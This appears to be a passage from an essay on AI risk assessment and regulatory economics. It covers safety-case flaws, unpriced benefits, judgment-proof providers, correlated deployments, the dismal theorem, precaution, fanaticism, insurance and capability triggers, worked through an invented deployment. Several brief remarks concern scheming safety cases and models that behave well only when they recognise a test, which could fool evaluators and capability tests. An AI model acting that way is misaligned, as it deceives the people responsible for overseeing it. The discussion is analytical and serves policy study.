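For deployment C, the correction is smaller because the stated risk is higher. With the same 1% chance that the safety argument is flawed, and the same 1 in 1,000 risk if it is, C's expected loss rises from $10 million to only $10.9 million. But arguments about AI safety are newer than those about particle physics, and flaws may be far more common. For example, Google DeepMind's argument about scheming assumed that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites Knight Capital as a counterexample. The trading firm lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after someone installed faulty code. If C's safety argument had a 20% chance of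 being flawed, C's expected loss would be $28 million.

The best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. If each argument has a 1% chance of failing, and they fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 times, and the risk in the example falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Two teams that rely on the same test results aren't independent, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would mislead both. Ord and colleagues also suggest that one team try to estimate the risk objectively while another tries to demonstrate it, with several rounds of criticism.

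### Costs with prices and benefits without them

A company can usually work out what a safeguard costs from salaries and invoices, but it has no record of what a catastrophe that didn't happen would have cost. If an assessor leaves that figure blank, the safeguard appears to have a cost and no benefit.

American environmental regulation shows how this can happen. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule on gas turbines in January 2026, it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two common air pollutants. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* reports that the agency still estimated the rule's cost to industry, at about $22.6 million a year. The EPA's reason was that its earlier figures had given the public "false precision and confidence", according to the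 Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026).

The missing figures could be large. Under the previous administration, the EPA estimated that a rule on fine particles would bring as much as $77 in health benefits for every dollar spent, Newsday reports. Jeff Holmstead, who once ran the EPA's air office, says in GBH's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits* (2026) that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to put a money value on both sides.

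One administration did this deliberately, but unpriced benefits were common before it. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, examined 45 EPA analyses of major rules from 2002 to 2015 and found that 80% left some benefits out of the figures. If an agency with decades of health data can't price everything, a company is even less likely to have a good price for a disaster that has never happened.

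But leaving effects unpriced can also favor safety rules. Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, note that regulators sometimes decline to price costs as well. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis* quotes their concern that agencies may also use unquantified benefits to justify rules that aren't worth their cost. Some burdens of AI oversight go unpriced too. If C's provider makes its model refuse more computer security questions, it can count the engineers' hours but not the flaws that honest users would have fixed with the model's help.

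An assessor who can't estimate the chance of a disaster can calculate how high it would have to be for a safeguard to pay for itself. This is called breakeven analysis. Suppose a safeguard for C costs $2 million a year and would halve the chance of the $100 billion disaster:

breakeven chance = $2 million ÷ (0.5 × $100 billion) = 1 in 25,000

The provider now has to decide only whether the chance is above or below 1 in 25,000. That is easy if every serious estimate is on the same side. If the estimates run from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 1,000, as the three experts' did, this comparison doesn't settle the decision, but it does make it harder to treat an unknown benefit as zero.

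### Rules that leave rare risks out

Some rules exclude rare risks before anyone estimates them. The Council's draft of the AI Act would have covered only the risks "most likely to occur", and Canada's tool gives an unknown answer the lowest score. The final Act covers "reasonably foreseeable" risks, which is much better, because an event such as a nuclear meltdown can be foreseeable without being likely. The wording still excludes risks that no reasonable person has thought of.

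Any rule about which risks to consider has to exclude some. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can completely disprove that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. They reply that there is no plausible way for this to happen, and that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to destroy the world. Similarly, a regulator can ignore a risk if somebody has looked for a way it could come about and nobody can describe one.

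The EU's code requires providers to look for unexpected behaviour with open-ended tests and to gather other evidence, for instance from incident databases or panels of experts. According to the code's recital on the precautionary principle, the principle is particularly important when scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment, so providers should consider where current trends in the use and development of models are heading when they identify risks. This prevents a provider from ignoring a danger just because today's models can't cause it. But the recital only guides how people interpret the code's duties, and it doesn't specify how much precaution is enough.

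The code's safety margin is more concrete. When providers decide whether a risk is acceptable, they must leave a margin in case the model becomes more capable after the assessment, the assessment missed something, or safeguards fail or people get around them. The code doesn't set the size of the margin, but it mentions the past accuracy of similar assessments as something to consider, and a provider could use this to calculate one. If its earlier forecasts had been up to 21 times too low, like OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking, it could treat a predicted rate of 1 in 100,000 as a possible rate of about 1 in 4,800. That would be too cautious for most behaviours, since most of OpenAI's forecasts were much closer, but reasonable for the few that could contribute to a disaster.

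Sometimes an assessor knows what could go wrong but can't assign it a probability. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes this as unusual for regulators, though it may be more common with AI. Legal Planet's *Cost Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) proposes that agencies in this position say so openly, explain why the outcome matters, summarise the credible evidence and evaluate it with generally accepted methods. Readers still won't have a probability, but they will know that the analysis lacks one.

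### Why estimates can also be too high

The best reply is that people often overreact to rare disasters, especially ones they can picture. Sunstein calls one cause "probability neglect," in which people who feel strongly about an outcome give little thought to how likely it is. His 2002 article of that name cites an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. For the same chances of losing $20, the answers were $1 and $18.

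If voters and officials react to an AI disaster as the participants did to a shock, they may demand nearly as much protection from a remote danger as from a likely one. But the experiment measured what people would pay when they already knew the probability, so it doesn't show that experts' estimates of unknown probabilities are too high. Probability neglect also requires a vivid picture of the harm, so it could lead people to exaggerate the risk of a robot uprising while ignoring the risk of a dull failure in widely used software.

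There is more direct evidence that forecasts of disasters can be too high. Henderson and colleagues note that some models of Covid, including one from Warwick University, predicted far more infections than occurred. A comparison of 61 such models suggested that the worst ones left out how people change their behaviour when they see danger. During NotPetya, a destructive cyberattack in 2017, companies that heard about the attack likewise switched off their computers before it reached them. An estimate for C that assumes nobody would react to a spreading attack could therefore exaggerate the damage. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues were also too high more often than too low.

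Risk estimates can be too low or too high, depending on how people made them. An estimate is probably too low if it relies only on a clean record, or if it is a tiny number from a single unchecked argument. It is probably too high if people based it on the worst scenario they could imagine and assumed that nobody would respond.

Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether an estimate correctly predicts smaller, more common accidents, which can catch both errors. Suppose losses from deployments like C follow the pattern that Henderson and colleagues found, so that a loss ten times smaller is 5.5 times more common. If the chance of a $100 billion loss is 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of a loss of at least $100 million is about 1 in 60. A regulator who watched 200 such deployments for a year should then see about three losses of at least $100 million. The estimate of 1 in 10,000 is probably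 too low if there are 20, and probably too high if there are none, which would happen less than 4% of the time if the estimate were right. The check fails if the largest disasters have different causes from the smaller ones, as they might if a new model could do something that no earlier model could.

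## Whether the weighing undercounts rare catastrophes

Even a correct estimate can lead to a bad decision. Suppose deployment C does have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster, so its expected loss is $10 million a year. A proportionality test could still require too little oversight if the provider can't pay for the disaster, if regulators judge each deployment separately, or if an average is the wrong way to measure a harm nobody can recover from. It could also require too much, because a large enough harm seems to justify almost any expense, however unlikely the harm.

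### Losses that a company can't pay

Suppose C's provider has $1 billion in assets. (This figure, like all the others for deployment C, is invented.) A court could order it to pay for the whole disaster, but it can lose only what it has. Its own expected loss is therefore

0.0001 × $1 billion = $100,000 a year

Lawyers call a person or company that can't pay a court's judgment "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that judgment-proof companies tend to engage in too many risky activities and take too few precautions. An electric company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because it would never have to pay for most of that damage. Once the plant is running, the company also has too little reason to spend money on safety.

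C's provider has the same problem with the safeguard from the breakeven example, which costs $2 million a year and halves the chance of disaster. The safeguard saves society $5 million a year but saves the provider only $50,000, so a provider that thinks only of its own money will refuse it.

The liability rule makes some difference. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it was careless. Shavell found that a negligence rule gives a judgment-proof company a stronger incentive to take care, because proper care frees it from all liability. Suppose the safeguard cost only $80,000 a year. Under strict liability, the safeguard would still save the provider only $50,000, so the provider would refuse it. Under negligence, the safeguard would save the full $100,000, so the provider would buy it. But the provider would not spend $2 million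 under either rule.

Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to make AI companies pay for such disasters in advance. Tort law is the law on compensating people for harm. Weil wants courts to add punitive damages when an AI system causes a harm that the company can afford to pay for, but that could have been a catastrophe. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance each year that C's model causes a smaller accident of this kind. The provider escapes $9.9 million of the yearly expected loss, so to charge for it a court would have to add

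$9.9 million ÷ 0.01 = $990 million

to the compensation. That is nearly everything the provider owns. If the chance of a smaller accident were only 1 in 1,000, the damages would have to be $9.9 billion, and the provider would be judgment-proof against those too.

The proposal also depends on having smaller accidents to punish, and Weil concedes that it can deter only large disasters linked to more likely, smaller ones. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that companies might eliminate the small accidents without doing much about the catastrophe. The damages should therefore depend heavily on how closely the small accidents are connected to the catastrophe.

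Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate advanced AI properly. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. For C, punitive damages could do a lot to prevent a catastrophe, since people would probably use the model for small cyberattacks before anyone managed a huge one. Punitive damages would do little to prevent a disaster that comes without warning, so regulators would have to require safeguards beforehand.

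### A thousand small risks

A 1 in 10,000 chance may seem too small to worry about. But if 1,000 independent deployments like C are in use, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is

1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

Over ten years, the cumulative risk is 63%. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, warn against excusing such risks as "one-off". If it is reasonable to take a small risk of ruin once, it seems just as reasonable to take it again, and anyone who keeps doing so will eventually be ruined.

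Expected loss accounts for this total. Each deployment has an expected loss of $10 million a year, so a thousand of them have an expected loss of $10 billion. If every provider spent the right amount on its own deployment, total spending would be about right too.

A regulator that ignores any yearly chance of catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 would ignore a thousand deployments that each fall below that threshold, even if their combined risk is large. Regulators can also overlook the combined risk when one measure could protect many deployments but nobody adds up the benefits. Suppose a $50 million investigation of a model would remove 10% of the risk wherever people use it. The investigation looks like a waste of money if it prevents $1 million a year in expected losses from one deployment, but across a thousand such deployments it would prevent $1 billion a year.

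The 9.5% figure also assumes that the deployments fail independently. If all 1,000 use the same model, one flaw could make them all fail together, just as a faulty update could affect every claim in deployment A.

| Source of the risk in 1,000 deployments | Chance of any disaster in a year | What happens then | Average number of disasters per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each deployment's own faults | 9.5% | Usually one disaster | 0.1 |
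| Half from a flaw they share | 4.9% | Usually one, but there is a 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Entirely from a flaw they share | 0.01% | 1,000 disasters | 0.1 |

So a shared model makes disasters rarer but far larger, and it makes a quiet record less reassuring. Taleb and colleagues give the 2008 financial crash as an example. Financial firms had become increasingly dependent on one another, but the record since the 1980s was so stable that people called the period "the great moderation", and anyone who judged the danger from that record was misled.

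Adding up the expected losses from separate deployments can also exaggerate the risk. Suppose a flaw in the shared model would cause a single $100 billion disaster, to which all 1,000 deployments contributed. Society's expected loss would then be $10 million a year, and adding up the separate figures would overstate it a thousandfold. A regulator has to examine how the deployments are connected to find out whether the total is overstated.

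### The dismal theorem

For the very worst disasters, there may be a problem with using averages at all. The economist Martin Weitzman argued this about climate change, in a result he called the dismal theorem. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, explains the reasoning without most of the mathematics:

1. People learn probabilities largely from experience, and they have very little experience of extreme events. They are therefore unsure about the probabilities themselves.
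2. This uncertainty makes the tails fatter. Even if outcomes follow a normal bell curve, someone who has to estimate its spread from a few observations should give extreme outcomes a higher probability than the bell curve does.
3. The poorer people are, the more it hurts them to lose another dollar. In a standard economic model, the harm grows without limit as people's consumption approaches zero.
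4. If the harm grows fast enough compared with how quickly the probability shrinks, the expected loss is infinite. Society should then be willing to give up everything it produces to avoid the risk.

William Nordhaus, whose work on climate policy Weitzman had criticised, replied that this happens only under special conditions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, sets them out in a simplified version. Suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its present level is proportional to c^a, so that a smaller a means a fatter tail. Let α measure how quickly a dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer. If α is 2, for example, a dollar is worth four times as much to someone who has half as much. The expected loss is infinite only if

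α ≥ a + 1

Suppose a is 3, so that a collapse leaving half as much consumption is one-eighth as likely. If α is 2, each halving of consumption doubles the harm, so it adds a quarter as much to the expected loss as the halving before it, and the total is finite. If α is 5, each halving multiplies the harm by 16, so it adds twice as much as the one before it, and the total is infinite.

To see which case is closer to reality, Nordhaus collected data on falls in output per person in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He estimated a at about 4.2 for all large declines and about 2.4 for the worst, in which output fell by more than 70%. If a is 3, α would have to be at least 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people's normal aversion to risk. But if a is 2.4, as he estimated for the worst declines, an α of 3.4 is enough. That estimate is based on very few cases, and none of them was a collapse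 of the whole world economy, in which no other country could have sent help.

Nordhaus also thinks it is unrealistic to treat a total collapse as infinitely bad. If it were infinitely bad, society would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He adds that the theorem doesn't include policies. If no policy could prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes shouldn't affect which policy to choose.

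Weitzman agrees that nobody would really pay an infinite amount. He replies that people can make the answer finite by capping the harm or cutting off the tail, but the answer then depends on where they do it. Deployment C shows how much this can matter. Suppose a loss ten times as large is 5.5 times rarer, as Henderson and colleagues found for cyberattacks, and count each loss as the smallest in its tenfold range:

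| Largest loss that the assessor counts | C's expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| $100 billion | $10 million |
| $1 trillion | $26 million |
| $10 trillion | $56 million |

An assessor could choose any of these limits without making an obvious mistake, and the choice alone changes the justified budget more than fivefold. Nordhaus's objections work well against an infinite loss, but they don't stop the budget from depending on the chosen limit. Weitzman accepts that most cost-benefit analyses don't have this problem, because the losses they deal with are limited. Losses are also limited in deployment B, where the coding agent can't destroy much more than the company that uses it.

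### Precaution and its critics

Taleb and colleagues think some risks shouldn't be weighed against benefits. These are risks of ruin, meaning total and irreversible harm to society, such as human extinction. Because such harm lasts forever, they treat it as infinite, so no finite benefit can make up for it. They think anyone whose actions might cause ruin should have to show with near certainty that those actions are safe. They apply this precautionary principle to genetically modified crops but not to nuclear energy, because they think the harm from nuclear energy is more limited and better understood.

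This approach is attractive because a regulator can apply it without knowing the probability. The regulator needs to find out whether the harm could spread, for instance by tracing how systems depend on one another. C probably doesn't qualify, because a $100 billion disaster would ruin the provider but the rest of society could recover. It would qualify if the same attack could permanently disable the systems that people everywhere need to survive.

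If ruin is treated as an infinite harm, its expected loss is infinite whether the chance is one in two or one in a million. A safeguard that halves the chance then appears to achieve nothing, which can't be right. Taleb and colleagues would avoid this problem by refusing any option that could lead to ruin, but that works only if some option carries no such risk.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that strong versions of the principle lead "in no direction at all" because acting and not acting usually both carry risks. In his view, the principle seems helpful only because people overlook some of those risks. They notice losses more than missed benefits, assume that nature is safer than technology, and forget that regulation has side effects. Withholding an AI model, for example, would also take it away from the honest users who fix software with it.

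*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins, 2022) gives the example of a heart drug that would probably save thousands of lives. Experts put the chance that its trials missed a serious long-term danger at 0.001%. A regulator that always avoids the worst possible outcome has to reject the drug. In a pandemic, the same regulator could not choose any policy, because none rules out the worst outcome.

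Taleb and colleagues can reply that the drug doesn't threaten society with ruin, so their principle doesn't apply to it. This is a fair answer for drugs, but some technologies might either cause ruin or prevent it. Phillips-Robins mentions AI and research on dangerous pathogens, which could start the next pandemic or help to stop it. Anyone making a decision about such a technology needs at least a rough idea of which outcome is more likely.

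Sunstein (2006) later defended a narrower principle of his own in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, which accepts that it makes sense to guard against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. One reason is that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe. Another is that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. These reasons support more careful weighing and don't require a regulator to abandon it.

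### Tiny chances of vast harm

If a regulator multiplies probabilities by harms, a large enough harm can outweigh everything else. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) illustrates this with a donor who has $2,000. The money could prevent one death from malaria for certain, or it could pay for speculative research with a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible in the far future. On a common view of what makes an outcome valuable, the research has the higher expected value even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer a tiny chance of a vast benefit to any certain, modest one. The same problem arises when the aim is to avoid a vast harm.

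Deployment C isn't a case of fanaticism, because engineers and insurers routinely deal with yearly risks of 1 in 10,000. But suppose a critic says there is also a 1 in a trillion chance each year that C's model contributes to human extinction. Phillips-Robins cites Richard Posner's minimum estimate of the cost of extinction, $600 trillion, which would add only $600 a year to the expected loss. If the critic multiplies that cost by a billion to include future generations, the added loss becomes $600 billion a year, and no provider could spend enough on oversight. Nobody can check which value is right, or whether the chance is 1 in a trillion.

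Ignoring such tiny probabilities is hard to do consistently, though it is the obvious solution. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, which seems a good trade. He then offers a slightly lower chance of 100 years, and so on. After 50,000 trades, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of an almost unimaginably long life, and dies that night.

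Each trade looked sensible, but together they were a disaster. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- It is reckless: it gives up any sure benefit for a tiny enough chance of a big enough one.
- It is timid: at some point it refuses any increase in the benefit, however enormous, to avoid a very slight increase in risk.
- It is inconsistent in its rankings: it can prefer B to A and C to B without preferring C to A.

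The same choice arises for harms, which matter more for oversight. A reckless regulator would accept a guaranteed harm of any size to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently larger one. A timid regulator might refuse to make a disaster vastly smaller if that also made it very slightly more likely.

Wilkinson notes that Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have proposed ignoring outcomes whose probability is small enough, while many economists would limit how much any outcome can count. Wilkinson argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to even stranger results, since a choice can then depend on an absurdly small difference in probability, or on events it can't affect, such as how people lived in ancient Egypt. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) also finds that nobody can fully satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues that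 if the theory leads to paradox when values are huge, people can decide without it.

According to Phillips-Robins, the US Supreme Court has allowed agencies to round small and uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances. But a company can divide a risk until each part is small enough to ignore. If regulators disregarded yearly chances of disaster below 1 in 50,000, C's provider could split its service into ten deployments, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000. So any such threshold should apply to the total risk from a model, and it should be far below 1 in 10,000.

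Phillips-Robins would rather have agencies do the calculation but distrust it when it relies on a tiny chance of an enormous effect. The more extraordinary the claimed effect, the more likely someone has made a mistake. An agency should therefore also be able to explain in words why the danger is plausible. That is easy for C, since researchers can test whether a model finds flaws in software, but it may be impossible for the critic's 1 in a trillion chance of extinction.

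### Faults in the method and faults in its use

Most of what goes wrong for C comes from poor weighing rather than from proportionality itself. A provider that counts only its own losses could also count other people's, and a regulator that looks at one deployment at a time could consider many together.

Ruin and fanaticism are problems for the weighing method itself. A proportionality test needs a finite figure for the harm, or at least a rough comparison with the burden. If nobody can defend a particular figure, users will choose one that justifies what they already wanted. A gross disproportion factor doesn't solve this, because it multiplies the same doubtful figure.

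### What the remedies would cost

Several changes to the rules could correct these faults. The costs below are invented.

| Remedy | Fault it corrects | Yearly cost for C |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance of $5 billion | The provider can't pay for the disaster | A premium of $500,000, plus the insurer's expenses and profit |
| One review of all 1,000 deployments that share a model | Regulators judge deployments one at a time | $20,000, as C's share of a $20 million review |
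| A disproportion factor that rises to 10 for the worst harms | Averages may understate harms that are hard to recover from | Up to $100 million |
| A floor that requires the safeguard | The provider can't pay, or nobody can defend a figure for the harm | $2 million |
| A capability trigger | Nobody can check the probability | $45,000 for tests, plus $2 million if they show a dangerous ability |

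Insurance makes a company pay for expected harm in advance. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, this person can expect to pay $1,000. With $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000. For C, $5 billion of cover on top of its assets would raise the provider's expected cost from $100,000 to $600,000 a year. That is still 6% of the expected harm, and the $2 million safeguard would save the provider only $300,000.

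Cover for the remaining $99 billion would work much better. The fair premium would be $9.9 million, and the safeguard would cut the provider's total cost by $5 million, so the provider would buy the safeguard. But few insurers, if any, could pay out $99 billion. The problem is worse when deployments share a model, because they could all fail together. If 1,000 deployments each had $5 billion of cover and all failed at once, insurers would owe $5 trillion.

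Shavell adds that insurance encourages care only if the insurer can see how careful the company is and adjusts the premium accordingly. Otherwise, an insured company may take less care than an uninsured one, since it has less of its own money at risk. An insurer of C would therefore need reports from outside evaluators with good access to the provider. The government could instead require a minimum level of assets, but requiring C's provider to own $100 billion would exclude many smaller companies that could afford to pay for the expected harm.

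Reviewing deployments together is cheap by comparison. The $20 million review would pay for itself if it prevented 0.2% of the $10 billion in expected yearly losses. The EU's rules for general-purpose models already provide part of such a review, because they apply to the model and not to each use. A full review would also examine which deployments could fail at the same time and whether operators could quickly switch to another model. Deployers would have to share how they use the model, and some would want to keep that secret.

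A disproportion factor that rises with severity allows for losses beyond an assessor's cut-off. At a factor of 10, C's provider would have to pay $45 million for a measure that prevents $5 million of expected loss. This is hard to justify if the $10 million estimate is sound, but less so if the true figure might be $56 million. The factor has to apply to society's loss, because applying it to the provider's own loss of $100,000 would require the provider to spend at most $1 million.

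A floor is a minimum measure that applies whatever the result of the weighing, so a company can't avoid it by estimating a low risk. But harmless systems have to meet it too. Suppose a regulator requires the $2 million safeguard from 50 providers, of which only ten have models as dangerous as C's. The safeguards would cost $100 million a year and prevent $50 million of expected loss.

A capability trigger can fix this by requiring the safeguard only if tests show that a model has a dangerous ability. Testing all 50 models at $45,000 each costs $2.25 million, and safeguards for the ten dangerous ones cost $20 million. The benefit is still $50 million, at less than a quarter of the cost. If the tests miss two of the ten, the benefit falls to $40 million, which is still more than twice the cost. But the two missed models might be the ones that can recognise a test, and those could be the most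 dangerous.

Neither a floor nor a trigger makes a company pay for the harm that remains. Shavell points out that a company that only has to follow safety rules may still take up an activity that does more harm than good. With the safeguard in place, C still imposes an expected loss of $5 million a year on other people. If the model's benefits to its provider and users were worth only $3 million a year, society would be better off without it, but the provider could make money by releasing it. Insurance could correct this if it covered enough of the loss. In a talk announced by Harvard College (2026), Weil proposed combining the two approaches by requiring more insurance as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities increase.
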